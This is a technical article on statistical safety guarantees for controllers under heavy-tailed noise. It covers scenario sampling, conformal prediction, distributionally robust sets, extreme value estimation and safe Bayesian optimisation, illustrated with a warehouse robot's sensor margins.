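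β ≤ Σ C(N, i) δⁱ (1−δ)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d−1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. With one adjustable quantity, this is (1−δ)^N, the zero-failure count. For a δ of one in a thousand and 95% confidence, ten quantities require about 15,700 samples and a hundred require about 117,000.

At most d of the N samples determine the best design, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. Suppose the designer draws one more sample. It can violate the design only if it is one of the samples that determine the best design for all N + 1. Whatever the shape of the tail, each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be one of these, so the average probability of a violation is at most d/(N + 1).

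The theorem above requires no finite moments, so it still applies when heavy-tailed noise has no finite mean. Ye and Tang suggest that such noise may invalidate scenario sampling because the law of large numbers may not hold, but that is a problem for estimating an average cost. In practice, heavy tails are more likely to leave the designer with no feasible design, because one sample requires a margin larger than the warehouse.

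Split conformal prediction uses the same idea to put an interval around any model's forecasts, even if the model fits badly. Suppose the robot predicts where pedestrians will walk. The designer keeps n recorded cases out of training, measures the model's error in each, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1−δ), rounded up. If the new case and the n recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. It therefore exceeds the chosen error with probability at most δ.

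With 999 recorded cases and a δ of 1%, the designer uses the 990th smallest error. With a δ of one in a thousand, the designer uses the largest. For any smaller δ, the formula gives the thousandth smallest of 999 errors, which does not exist. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) explains that the interval is infinite by convention whenever δ is below 1/(n + 1). A finite interval at a δ of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 cases. The paper avoids the infinite interval by fitting a tail distribution to the largest errors, which reintroduces an assumption about the tail.

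The conformal guarantee is also an average over all the sets of recorded cases that the designer might have collected. With 999 cases and a δ of one in a thousand, 37% of such sets give a true failure probability above one in a thousand, and 5% give one above about three in a thousand, in line with the 3/n rule. Conformal prediction needs only a third as many cases as the zero-failure count for the same δ because it doesn't give 95% confidence in the particular interval that the designer gets.

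It also averages over conditions. If the designer sets the low-sun sensor's margin at 24.6 centimetres, the overall failure probability is 1%, as intended, but it is 0.7% in ordinary light and 31% in low sun. Pasche and colleagues note that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage under every condition without further assumptions.

Recent controllers use these methods when the noise distribution is unknown. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) makes no parametric assumption about the noise. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) presents a filter that changes a controller's commands only when they would be unsafe. The filter needs only the quantiles of the noise, the levels that errors exceed with given probabilities.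 To keep the chance of any violation in N steps below δ, it allows each step a violation probability of 1−(1−δ)^(1/N), almost the same as the δ/N from Boole's inequality. For the warehouse robot's run of a thousand readings, the designer must therefore either collect about a million noise samples or assume something about the tail.

None of these methods limits how bad a violation is. A designer who sets the margin at the largest recorded error knows roughly how often a later error will exceed it, but not by how much. Del Castillo and Puig give a partial answer, assuming only that x·P(X > x) decreases beyond the largest recorded error M, as it does for a power law with α above 1. Then, with 95% confidence, the probability that an error exceeds a larger value v is at most 3M/(nv). Doubling the margin halves this bound, so lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million requires a margin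 a thousand times as large.

The guarantees also apply only to the conditions that produced the data. Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in conditions, but the designer has to know enough about the change to choose the weights.

### Guarding against a set of distributions

A designer who expects conditions to change can plan for the worst distribution in a set. A distributionally robust chance constraint requires P(X > m) ≤ δ for every distribution in the set. Cantelli's margin satisfies this constraint for the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance. More often, the set contains all distributions within a distance r of a reference distribution fitted to data. The choice of distance measure then mostly determines how far the worst tail extends.

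Caserta and colleagues give formulas for two Wasserstein-type distances, which measure how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the reference distribution is a sample of 2,995 errors, the largest of which is 34 centimetres, and the allowed distance r is one millimetre. If r limits how far any error may move, the margin for a one-in-a-million risk is 34.1 centimetres, because no error can be more than a millimetre larger than the largest recorded one. If r limits only the average movement, a millionth of the probability can move by a kilometre, so the margin is one kilometre. Caserta and colleagues recommend calibrating r separately for each distance, but calibrating on typical errors would not show which distance gives the right tail.

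Other sets limit how much more likely an event may become. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution P from a reference Q is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. The Rényi divergence of order η, for η above 1, is

D(P, Q) = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^η])/(η−1)

where P/Q is the ratio of the densities and E_Q is an average under Q. It approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence as η approaches 1, and a higher order penalises large ratios more heavily.

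Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, show how much the choice of divergence matters. If an alternative distribution raises an event's probability from its reference value q to p, the Kullback-Leibler divergence increases by roughly p·ln(p/q). Because q appears only inside the logarithm, the alternative can make a nearly impossible event far more likely while adding little divergence. With the divergence limit r set to 0.01, an event with a reference probability of one in a million can have a probability of 1.6 in a thousand. A Rényi set of order 2 with the same r allows only 0.1 in a thousand.

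The difference grows further out, as the table shows for a reference with an exponential tail and one with a power-law tail.

| Distance that defines the set | Worst tail, exponential reference | Worst tail, power-law reference with index α above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, largest movement | exponential | power law, index α |
| Wasserstein, average movement | power law, index 1 | power law, index 1 |
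| Rényi, order η | light | power law, index α(η−1)/η |
| Kullback-Leibler | power law, index 1 | falls only like 1/ln x |

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) reaches the same index for Rényi sets, and finds that a chi-squared divergence set also halves α, like the Rényi set of order 2. With a power-law reference, a Kullback-Leibler set is practically useless for strict δ. When α is 3, r is 0.01 and δ is one in a million, the margin in standard deviations is a number with more than 1,400 digits. Blanchet and Murthy therefore favour Rényi sets for rare events, as does *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019).

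However, Rényi sets can leave out the danger the designer had in mind. Suppose the engineers test the sensor on cloudy days and fit a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A Rényi set of order 2 around this Gaussian, with r at 0.01, gives a margin of 64 centimetres for a one-in-a-million risk. The distribution that includes low sun requires 1.9 metres. No finite r would include that distribution in the set, because its Rényi divergence of order 2 from the Gaussian is infinite. A Kullback-Leibler set contains it once r reaches about 0.077, but the margin is then 39 metres.

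Blanchet and Murthy prove that for Rényi sets, the worst tail index depends on the order η and the tail of the reference distribution, not on the radius r. More data may justify a smaller r, but the designer still has to choose the order and a reference distribution whose tail is believable beyond the largest recorded error.

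## Estimating a tail from data, and the limits of doing so

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, can be used to choose such a tail. Its main theorems show that the far tails of most well-known distributions take one of a few shapes. A designer can fit the right shape to the largest recorded errors and extrapolate to errors larger than any in the data. This takes far less data than counting violations, but the designer has to assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest recorded error, which the data can't confirm.

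### Three laws for the largest error

The largest of n independent errors is at most x only if all of them are, so

P(largest ≤ x) = (1 − P(X > x))ⁿ

If P(X > x) equals c/n, the right-hand side is close to exp(−c) for large n. The distribution of the largest error therefore depends on the levels that about one error in n exceeds, and these levels depend on the tail.

- For a power law with P(X > x) = x^(−α), the level z·n^(1/α) has a tail probability of z^(−α)/n. The largest error stays below this level with probability close to exp(−z^(−α)), which is the Fréchet law.
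- For an exponential tail with P(X > x) = exp(−x), the level ln n + z has a tail probability of exp(−z)/n. The limit is exp(−exp(−z)), the Gumbel law.
- For errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the level 1 − z/n has a tail probability of z/n. The limit is exp(−z), a case of the Weibull law.

Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko proved that if the largest error, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution, it follows one of these three laws. The formula exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)), where ξ is the shape parameter, covers all three.

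| Law | Shape parameter | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | ξ = 1/α, above zero | Pareto, Student-t, Cauchy |
| Gumbel | ξ = 0 | exponential, Gaussian, lognormal |
| Weibull | ξ below zero | uniform and some other bounded errors |

The lognormal has a heavy tail by the usual definition, but its ξ is zero, so an estimate of ξ near zero is weak evidence that a tail is light.

### Fitting the excesses over a threshold

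The largest error is only one number, and a test usually contains many large errors. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, describe how the same ξ governs all errors above a high threshold u. For an excess y over the threshold,

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution, and σ sets its scale. The formula is exact if the tail is exactly a power law. The probability of exceeding u + y, given that u has been exceeded, is then (1 + y/u)^(−α), which is the formula with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

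To extrapolate, the designer multiplies this by p, the fraction of readings above the threshold, sets the result equal to δ and solves for the margin:

m = u + (σ/ξ)·[(p/δ)^ξ − 1]

Suppose the engineers record 10,000 readings from the warehouse sensor, whose errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. About 100 errors exceed 26.2 centimetres. Beyond that point, a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/3 and σ = 9.3 centimetres fits the true tail closely. For a δ of one in a million, the formula gives a margin of 5.99 metres, and the correct margin is 5.96 metres. Verifying a margin at this δ by counting violations would have required about three million readings without a violation.

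But the engineers don't know ξ. When they estimate it from 100 excesses by maximum likelihood, the typical error is about 0.13. With σ unchanged, raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.47 increases the margin from 2.7 metres to 15 metres. Assuming an exponential tail would give a margin of 1.1 metres.

### The Hill estimator

If the designer is willing to assume a power law, there is a simpler and less variable way to estimate the tail index. When errors above u follow an exact power law, ln(X/u) exceeds s with probability exp(−αs). It therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, and the average of these logarithms estimates 1/α. The Hill estimator uses the k largest readings and takes the next largest as the threshold. Boucheron and Thomas (2015), in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, write it as

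H = (1/k)·[ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)]

where X₁ is the largest reading, X₂ the second largest and so on. The estimate of α is 1/H.

Take ten invented errors of 72, 36, 30, 27, 24, 20, 15, 10, 8 and 4 centimetres. With k = 4, the threshold is 24 centimetres.

| Error (cm) | Error ÷ 24 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 36 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 30 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| 27 | 1.125 | 0.118 |

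The logarithms add up to 1.845, so H is 0.461 and the estimated tail index is 2.2. If the largest error had been 48 centimetres instead of 72, the estimate would have been 2.8. *Generalized Rényi statistics* (Kevei and Viharos, 2024) gives the standard 95% confidence interval for 1/α as H·(1 ± 1.96/√k). Here the corresponding interval for α would run from 1.1 to more than 100, although the formula is meant for much larger k.

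The estimate also depends on k. The same ten errors give an α of 1.4 with k = 1 and 0.9 with k = 8. With a small k, the estimate depends on only a few readings, while a large k includes ordinary errors that don't follow the power law. The table shows both effects for 10,000 readings from the Student-t sensor, whose true index is 3.

| Readings used (k) | Threshold (cm) | Typical estimate of α | Random scatter |
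|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 2.96 | about 32% |
| 100 | 26 | 2.81 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 2.13 | about 3% |

With k at 1,000, the estimates vary little from one test to the next, but nearly all of them are wrong. An engineer who chose k for repeatability would pick the row of the table with the most bias. For this sensor the bias happens to be conservative, because it makes the tail look heavier than it is.

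Boucheron and Thomas analyse a method for choosing k from the data. The engineer starts with a small k and raises it for as long as the new estimate agrees with all the earlier ones, within their random scatter. The resulting estimate is only slightly less accurate than the one from the best k, but even that one may be poor. The error rate they give for well-chosen k implies that halving the error takes about 6 times as much data for a Student-t with one degree of freedom, 11 times for three and 128 times for ten. The requirement grows because a Student-t with more degrees of freedom resembles a power law only further out, where there are fewer readings.

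### Why overestimating the index is the dangerous error

Suppose the true tail index α is 2 and the estimate is 3. Under the true index, an error 100 times the threshold is 10,000 times rarer than one just above it. Under the estimate, it is a million times rarer, so the designer underestimates its probability by a factor of 100. For an error 1,000 times the threshold, the factor is 1,000. Gösgens and colleagues give the general rule that if the estimate is too high by a fraction θ, the probability of an error x times the threshold is too low by a factor of x^(θα), which grows without limit as x increases.

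An estimate of 1 would be wrong by the same amount in the other direction. The designer would then overestimate the frequency of the large error by a factor of 100 and choose a needlessly large margin, which can make the robot useless but doesn't make it dangerous.

The ordinary Hill estimator treats the two errors alike and overestimates α about half the time, even for an exact power law. Gösgens and colleagues therefore shrink the estimate to (1−θ)/H. They prove that the logarithm of the probability of still overestimating α falls in proportion to k, so that

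P(estimate > α) ≈ exp(−k·f(θ)), with f(θ) = −θ − ln(1−θ)

For θ = 0.3, f is −0.3 + 0.357, or 0.057. With k = 100, the exponent is −5.7 and the probability is about 0.3%. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorem leaves out factors that change more slowly than the exponential. For an exact power law, the probability is about 0.04%.

Shrinking the estimate introduces a bias that more data does not remove. If the true index is 3, the shrunken estimate settles around 2.1. When one reading in a hundred passes the threshold and δ is one in a million, this bias raises the margin from about 22 times the threshold to about 80 times. A smaller θ adds less to the margin but needs more data. At the given rate, reducing the probability of overestimating the index to one in a million takes about 240 top readings at θ = 0.3 and about 2,600 at θ = 0.1. If only the top 1% of errors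 follow the power law, the tests need about 24,000 and 260,000 readings in total, respectively.

No other scale-invariant estimator that uses the same k readings can reach this rate with less bias. Gösgens and colleagues found a better estimator that is not scale-invariant, but its estimate depends on whether the engineer measures errors in centimetres or metres.

The result accounts for random sampling error. It holds for every power-law tail once the sample is large enough, but the required size depends on how far out the power law begins, which the designer doesn't know.

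### A heavy tail that the sample does not reach

A distribution can look ordinary over the range of the data and still have a heavy tail beyond it. Suppose the sensor's errors are exactly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, up to 42.6 centimetres. One error in 100,000 is larger, and these larger errors follow a power law with index 1. A test of 1,000 readings has a 99% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the readings are the same as they would have been from a purely Gaussian sensor, so any estimator gives the same answer for both sensors. But for a δ of one in a million, the Gaussian sensor needs a margin of 48 centimetres and the other needs 4.3 metres.

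The switch can come at any level, and the index beyond it can be arbitrarily small. Gösgens and colleagues use this argument to show that an estimator that reliably avoids overestimating α, at one sample size for every such distribution, must give an answer near zero whatever the data. That answer is safe but useless, because it implies an enormous margin.

The test does limit how common the hidden errors can be. With the 48-centimetre margin, the sensor above fails nine times in a million instead of the intended once. A hidden tail that began at one in 10,000 would still go undetected in nine tests out of ten, and with the same index it would make failures about 80 times as common as intended. One that began at one in a hundred would almost certainly be detected. Hidden tails are therefore a problem mainly for guarantees with δ well below 1/n, which are the ones that need extrapolation.

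A larger sample doesn't remove the difficulty. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) consider the probability that the next reading exceeds every reading so far. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on this probability, but they prove that no method can estimate it to within a small percentage for every distribution. For any method, there is a distribution on which it fails at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

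Mossel and Ohannessian's proof first considers whole-number data and the total probability of all values not yet seen. They start from a distribution in which each value is half as likely as the one before, and split the probability of each value unevenly between two new ones. Reversing a single split gives a second distribution. With some small probability, the two distributions produce identical samples even though the probability of an unseen value is 40% higher under one than under the other, so no method can estimate it correctly for both. The proof guarantees only an error of at least 0.01% at least 0.01% of the time, and they did not try to find the largest values for which it works.

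They also point out that regular heavy tails are easier to learn than light ones in this setting. A standard estimator, based on the share of readings whose value occurred exactly once, works for power laws but fails for the distribution they started from. Heavy tails provide more rare values to learn from. This helps an engineer who already knows that the tail is regular, but it gives no way to check that it is.

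Even readings from beyond the point where the tail changes may not be enough to estimate its index accurately. *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails* (Novak, 2014) compares an exact power law with a version whose index changes slightly at a high level. In one pair calculated from Novak's formulas, the first distribution has an index of 1 throughout, while the second's index changes from 1 to 1.046 at about 22 times the smallest value. A sample of 10,000 has around 460 readings beyond that point. Yet any estimator will, for at least one of the two distributions, miss the true index by 0.023 or more at least 19% of the time. An error of that size has little effect on the estimated probability near the threshold, but the effect grows as the designer extrapolates further.

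These results explain why flexible models don't solve the problem. Engelke and colleagues note that neural networks assume almost nothing about how the data arise, so their behaviour is arbitrary where there are no data. They cite findings that data-driven weather models generalise to record-breaking weather less well than physical models do.

### Intervals that hold for a stated class of tails

Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, show why the data can't determine how wide a confidence interval for ξ should be. They consider all tails that approach a power law at or above a given speed. Departures from the power law bias the estimate of ξ, and some are too small to detect in a sample of the given size. An interval that is valid for the whole class must still allow for them. They prove that the average length of such an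 interval can't fall below a constant times the largest bias in the class, even if the true distribution is an exact power law.

The standard interval that Kevei and Viharos give ignores this bias. It is valid if the tail approaches a power law fast enough for the chosen k, a condition they say "cannot be verified in practice".

Sasaki and Wang's reply is to state the class and add its largest bias to the interval. The class contains tails whose departure from a power law is at most A·t^ρ at the level that a fraction t of errors exceed. The designer has to choose A and ρ. As a rule of thumb, Sasaki and Wang take ρ from the Student-t distribution and set A so that the bias is at most 10% of ξ. The 95% interval for ξ then becomes

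H·(1 ± (1.96/√k + 0.1))

With k = 100 and H = 1/3, this puts α between 2.3 and 4.3, compared with 2.5 and 3.7 for the standard interval. More data can shrink the first term but not the 10%. For the warehouse sensor, with a δ of one in a million and a threshold of 26 centimetres, the wider interval gives margins from about 2.3 to 14 metres, and a cautious designer would have to use 14 metres.

In their simulations, intervals that ignored the bias contained the true value far too rarely, while the wider intervals reached the intended coverage. Whether the 10% allowance is enough depends on k. For the Student-t sensor, the bias in H is about 7% of ξ when the engineers use the top 1% of readings and about 41% when they use the top 10%. The allowance covers the 7% bias but not the 41% bias, even though the rule behind it comes from the Student-t.

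Ideally, the designer could estimate from the data how quickly the tail approaches a power law, so that the confidence interval would be short for well-behaved tails and long for others. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient*, prove that no interval can do this for their whole class of tails. It becomes possible if the designer excludes distributions that are almost, but not quite, well behaved. The excluded set shrinks as the sample grows, but Carpentier and Kim show that it can't be much smaller than the one they use. The designer is then assuming that the sensor's errors don't follow one of the excluded distributions, which the data can't distinguish from well-behaved ones.

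The same kind of assumption also gets around Bahadur and Savage's result that no useful confidence interval for a mean works for every distribution. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) assumes that the tails are approximately generalized Pareto, and its inference about a mean is more reliable than the usual t-test's when tails are moderately heavy. It treats the number of extreme readings as small and fixed. Most theory lets that number grow without limit, so the uncertainty about ξ eventually disappears, which is seldom realistic for a single test.

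All these methods require the designer to describe the tail in advance. This is still a weaker assumption than Gaussian noise, and it is explicit, so a reviewer can challenge it.

### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche and colleagues apply this approach to forecasts, to replace the infinite intervals that split conformal prediction gives when δ is very small. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest 5% of the forecast errors in the calibration data, which is kept out of training.

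It is risky to extrapolate the error level that is exceeded with probability δ and use it as the margin, because the fit may be too optimistic. Pasche and colleagues instead calculate a confidence interval for an extreme error level and use its upper end as the margin. A new error can exceed this margin only if the interval misses the true level or the error exceeds the true level. If the designer allows each of these a probability of δ/2, the error exceeds the margin with probability at most δ.

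This is difficult with a δ of one in 100,000 and only 1,000 recorded cases. The level that five errors in a million exceed has to be estimated from fifty errors, and the interval for it can have only a five-in-a-million chance of missing the true level.

Pasche and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and values of δ from one in a thousand to one in 100,000. In the main experiment, the noise was Student-t, with a tail index between 3 and 10 that depended on the inputs. Simple extrapolation often gave too little coverage when δ was small and there were few cases. The version they recommend, which calculates the confidence interval by profile likelihood, met the coverage target on average in every setting when the underlying forecasts were ideal. With forecasts from a neural network, it fell slightly short in one setting, with 10,000 cases and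 the smallest δ. With Gaussian noise, the intervals were wider than necessary.

The calculation itself failed in up to 85% of repetitions in the hardest setting, which had 1,000 cases and the smallest δ. It failed in at most 2% with about 3,200 cases and never with 10,000. As a fallback, Pasche and colleagues recommend a bootstrap interval, which comes from refitting the tail to resampled data. It always gave a finite answer, but its coverage was slightly too low at the smallest δ.

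They also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern one day ahead, from rainfall and from the flow upstream over the previous ten days. They trained several models on data from 1939 to 1951, used the next ten years for calibration and tested on the following 38. Because floods are more common in late spring and summer, they gave more weight to calibration days from the same season. For a δ of one in 10,000, the ordinary conformal interval was infinite, while theirs was finite and not excessively wide. With ten years of calibration data, their method met the target for every model and every δ they tried. On 25 July 1973, the river rose above one model's original one-in-10,000 limit but stayed within the higher limit set by their method.

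The test is encouraging, but it can't confirm a δ this small. At one in 10,000, we would expect only 1.4 days in the 38 years to exceed the limit. Even if none had, we could conclude from the 3/n rule only that the true failure probability was below about two in 10,000, assuming the days are independent. Pasche and colleagues also left out the years after 1999 because the distribution of the river's flow had shifted substantially.

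Besides exchangeability, the extreme version requires the errors above the threshold to follow a generalized Pareto distribution closely enough for the confidence interval to be valid at the chosen δ. Theory supports this only in the limit of large samples and high thresholds. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the finite-sample guarantee and say that this is unavoidable when extrapolating beyond the data.

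## Experiments with controllers and optimisers under heavy-tailed noise

Ye and Tang's simulations showed how much the choice of tail can matter once a controller is running. Systems that learn as they run have an additional problem because they use noisy measurements to decide what to try next, and one large error can make a dangerous setting look safe.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Suppose the warehouse engineers want to tune how late the robot brakes. Later braking saves time but brings the robot closer to people. The engineers can test one setting at a time, and each test of a setting a gives a noisy measurement of its safety value q(a), the distance by which the robot stays outside its 50-centimetre limit. A setting is safe if q(a) is at least zero.

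Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting while trying only settings that are very probably safe. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt (2015), uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings have similar values. After each test, the model gives an estimate μ(a) for every setting a and an uncertainty s(a), which is small near settings the engineers have already tested. SafeOpt turns these into an interval, μ(a) ± b·s(a), and then works as follows.

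1. It starts from a few settings that the engineers know to be safe.
2. It adds the settings for which the lower end of the interval, with an allowance for how fast q can change between settings, is at least zero.
3. Among these, it picks out the settings that might be the best one or might reveal further safe settings.
4. It tests the most uncertain of them, updates the model and repeats.

The safety of the search therefore depends on the multiplier b. For any noise whatever, the error of the estimate satisfies

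|q(a) − μ(a)| ≤ (B + N/√η)·s(a)

Here B limits how sharply q can vary, η is a small constant that controls how closely the model follows the data, and N measures the total noise in the tests so far. The engineers have to know B in advance. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that this is difficult when q is unknown.

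The engineers can't observe N either, and this is where the sub-Gaussian assumption enters. If every error is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy R², then with probability at least 1−δ, at every step of the search,

N ≤ R·√(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/η))

where K is the matrix of similarities between the tested settings. The determinant grows slowly enough for repeated tests to help. After n tests of a single setting, the logarithm is only ln(1 + n/η), while s(a) has shrunk like √(η/n), so the noise part of the interval shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

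For heavy-tailed noise, no finite R satisfies the condition. An engineer can still enter a value for R and the algorithm will run, but the guarantee does not apply.

### Replacing the sub-Gaussian bound with simulated noise

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, keep the first inequality and replace the second. They assume that the engineers can sample from the noise distribution. At each step t, their algorithm draws m samples and uses the largest absolute value as a bound on that step's noise. N is then at most the square root of the sum of the squared bounds. The method is a simple case of the scenario approach. It needs no assumption about the tail and allows the noise to depend on the setting.

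Step t receives a share β_t = 6β/(π²t²) of the total β. The shares add up to β because the sum of 1/t² is π²/6. With one unknown function, the number of samples m must satisfy (1−δ)^m ≤ β_t. In the experiments, δ is 10% and β is 0.001, so m must be at least 71 at the first step and 171 at the 200th.

With 99.9% confidence in the sampled bounds, the noise at any given step exceeds its bound with probability at most 10%. The safety theorem gives a stronger guarantee with the same confidence, that the whole search stays safe with probability at least 90%.

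The proof seems to have a gap. It requires every noise value so far to stay within its bound, and a 10% chance of failure at each of 200 steps would not ensure that. In practice the bounds fail less often than that, since a new value exceeds the largest of m samples with probability 1/(m+1). Over 200 steps, we'd still expect about one value to exceed its bound. The slack in the other steps will usually compensate, because N depends on the sum of squares, but this doesn't prove the stated guarantee.

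Tokmak and colleagues ran three tests.

- The first had uniform noise between −0.001 and 0.001, and they gave the standard algorithm an R of 0.001. Both algorithms stayed safe and found the best setting about equally well.
- In the second, the noise was Student-t with ten degrees of freedom, multiplied by |a|/5, so larger settings were noisier. The standard algorithm explored too optimistically and tried unsafe settings. The new one explored more cautiously and stayed safe.
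- In the third, the new algorithm tuned two parameters of a controller for a simulated Franka Emika robot arm. The arm had to reach a target quickly with little effort, and the constraint was that its distance to the target had to fall fast enough. None of the 200 trials violated the constraint.

The second test is the important one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the heavy tail. Tokmak and colleagues set R to 0.00001 for the standard algorithm, while the noise at a setting of 0.5 had a scale of 0.1, which is 10,000 times larger. Gaussian noise of that scale would also have made the standard interval far too narrow. The researchers plot the violations but don't report a violation rate, so we can't tell how often the standard algorithm fails even with this R.

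The Student-t with ten degrees of freedom also has only mildly heavy tails, especially with δ at 10%. The largest of 71 samples is typically about 3.0 noise scales, compared with 2.7 for a Gaussian of the same standard deviation, so the new algorithm would have behaved almost identically with either. The robot arm experiment didn't test heavy tails, because its noise was Gaussian.

The need to sample from the true noise is a more serious limitation. In the experiments, the algorithm drew its samples from the same distribution that produced the errors. The warehouse engineers would have only a model or a set of recordings, and if they resampled from recordings, the bound could never exceed the largest recorded error. Tokmak and colleagues leave sampling from data to future work. For noise known only to be sub-Gaussian, they suggest sampling from a Gaussian with variance R² as a conservative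 substitute, but it isn't always conservative, because some sub-Gaussian distributions with the same R exceed three standard deviations several times as often as the Gaussian does.

The method also loses most of the benefit of repeated measurement. Each test adds another squared bound to the sum, so after n tests of one setting, N grows like √n. This cancels the shrinking of s(a), so the noise part of the interval stays about as large as a single step's noise bound, however many tests the engineers run. In the second experiment, that would be roughly ±0.3 at a setting of 0.5, for a function whose values lie between −1 and 1. The estimators that Lugosi and Mendelson review, by contrast, improve with more readings when the variance is finite. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general limit on how fast b grows and that, for some noise, the search may never finish. They cite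 optimisers for heavy-tailed rewards that need only a bound on a moment, but these don't handle safety constraints.

### Tolerating some violations

Zhang and colleagues avoid the bound on q by allowing a fixed share δ of the trials to be unsafe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) builds on this method and explains how it adjusts the interval. The algorithm keeps a running total that rises after each violation and falls slightly after each safe trial. As the total approaches one, b grows without limit, until only the settings known to be safe at the start remain. The guarantee comes from counting violations, so it doesn't depend on the Gaussian quantile in the formula for b.

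A small δ requires many trials, because the algorithm's target violation rate is positive only if the run has more than 1/δ trials. For δ = 0.001, that means more than 1,000. The engineers must also be able to tell whether each trial was safe. When the safety measurement is noisy, Zhang and colleagues require a known upper bound on the probability of large errors, which is again an assumption about the tail.

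### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is at least zero exactly when the system is in a safe state. A safety filter uses h to check each command and changes the command as little as possible to keep h from becoming negative at the next step. When disturbances can be of any size, the filter can keep h from becoming negative only with a given probability.

Teuwen and colleagues tested their filter, which needs only the quantiles of the disturbance, on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide. They chose a controller that steered towards the wall, so that only the filter kept the robot off it. With known Gaussian disturbances and an allowed 10% chance of leaving the corridor within 20 steps, the robot left in 3.7% of 5,000 runs. An older method based on expected values was far more cautious. With that method, the robot left in only 0.02% of runs at the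 same setting, and the method found no permissible command when the allowed probability was 1%.

They then gave the filter recorded disturbances instead of the distribution, using Laplace noise in one experiment and Student-t noise with eight degrees of freedom in another. For each wall, the filter uses one of the most extreme recorded disturbances as its margin. With more data, it can use a lower-ranked disturbance at the same confidence, and the margin comes closer to the true quantile. In 2,000 runs, the share that left the corridor therefore rose towards the allowed 10% as the data increased. It was slightly closer to 10% with the heavier-tailed Student-t noise.

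The result agrees with the theory, but the filter needs a lot of data. Under the paper's formula, it needs at least 2,015 recorded disturbances for an allowed probability of 10% over 20 steps with 99% confidence, and about 212,000 for an allowed probability of 0.1%.

A Gaussian filter might not have done very badly in the same test. A 10% probability spread over 20 steps and two walls is about 0.26% per step and wall. This Student-t noise would exceed a Gaussian margin for that probability, with the correct standard deviation, a little over twice as often as intended.

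### Reinforcement learning with a fitted tail

In reinforcement learning, a developer can penalise rare disasters by training a policy to minimise the average loss in, say, the worst 0.1% of runs. But with 2,000 simulated runs, that average comes from only two of them. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) instead fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the larger losses and calculate the average from the fit. They report better results than with the sample average, including when hedging a financial option. Their method changes one policy parameter at a time to measure its effect on the risk, which is too slow for a neural network.

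Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, remove this restriction by calculating the effect of all the parameters at once. They first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. It brought both parameters within 0.01 of their best values, but the losses came from a generalized Pareto distribution, the family the method fits. Training on the sample average followed a similar path.

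Pérez Mendoza and Godin's main experiment was again about hedging. A bank has sold an option that pays out if a share now priced at 100 ends above 140 after 63 trading days, and a neural network decides each day how many shares to hold against it. The simulated share price occasionally jumps, and its tail is heavy but falls faster than any power law. They trained one policy on the sample average of the worst 0.1% of losses and another on the fitted tail. They compared the two on 100,000 ordinary scenarios and on 3,000 scenarios in which the option's payout was among the highest 0.1%.

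| Hedging error | Ordinary, sample average | Ordinary, fitted tail | Extreme, sample average | Extreme, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail made little difference in ordinary scenarios and reduced the mean error by 43% in extreme ones. The advantage persisted across training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 scenarios. The 43% reduction in error doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

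The figures are also somewhat hard to reconcile. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary scenarios should have been just as extreme. Under the policy trained on the sample average, about five of those 100 should have given errors above 49, most of them well above. The largest error was only 50.09. This could have happened by chance, but it would be unusual.

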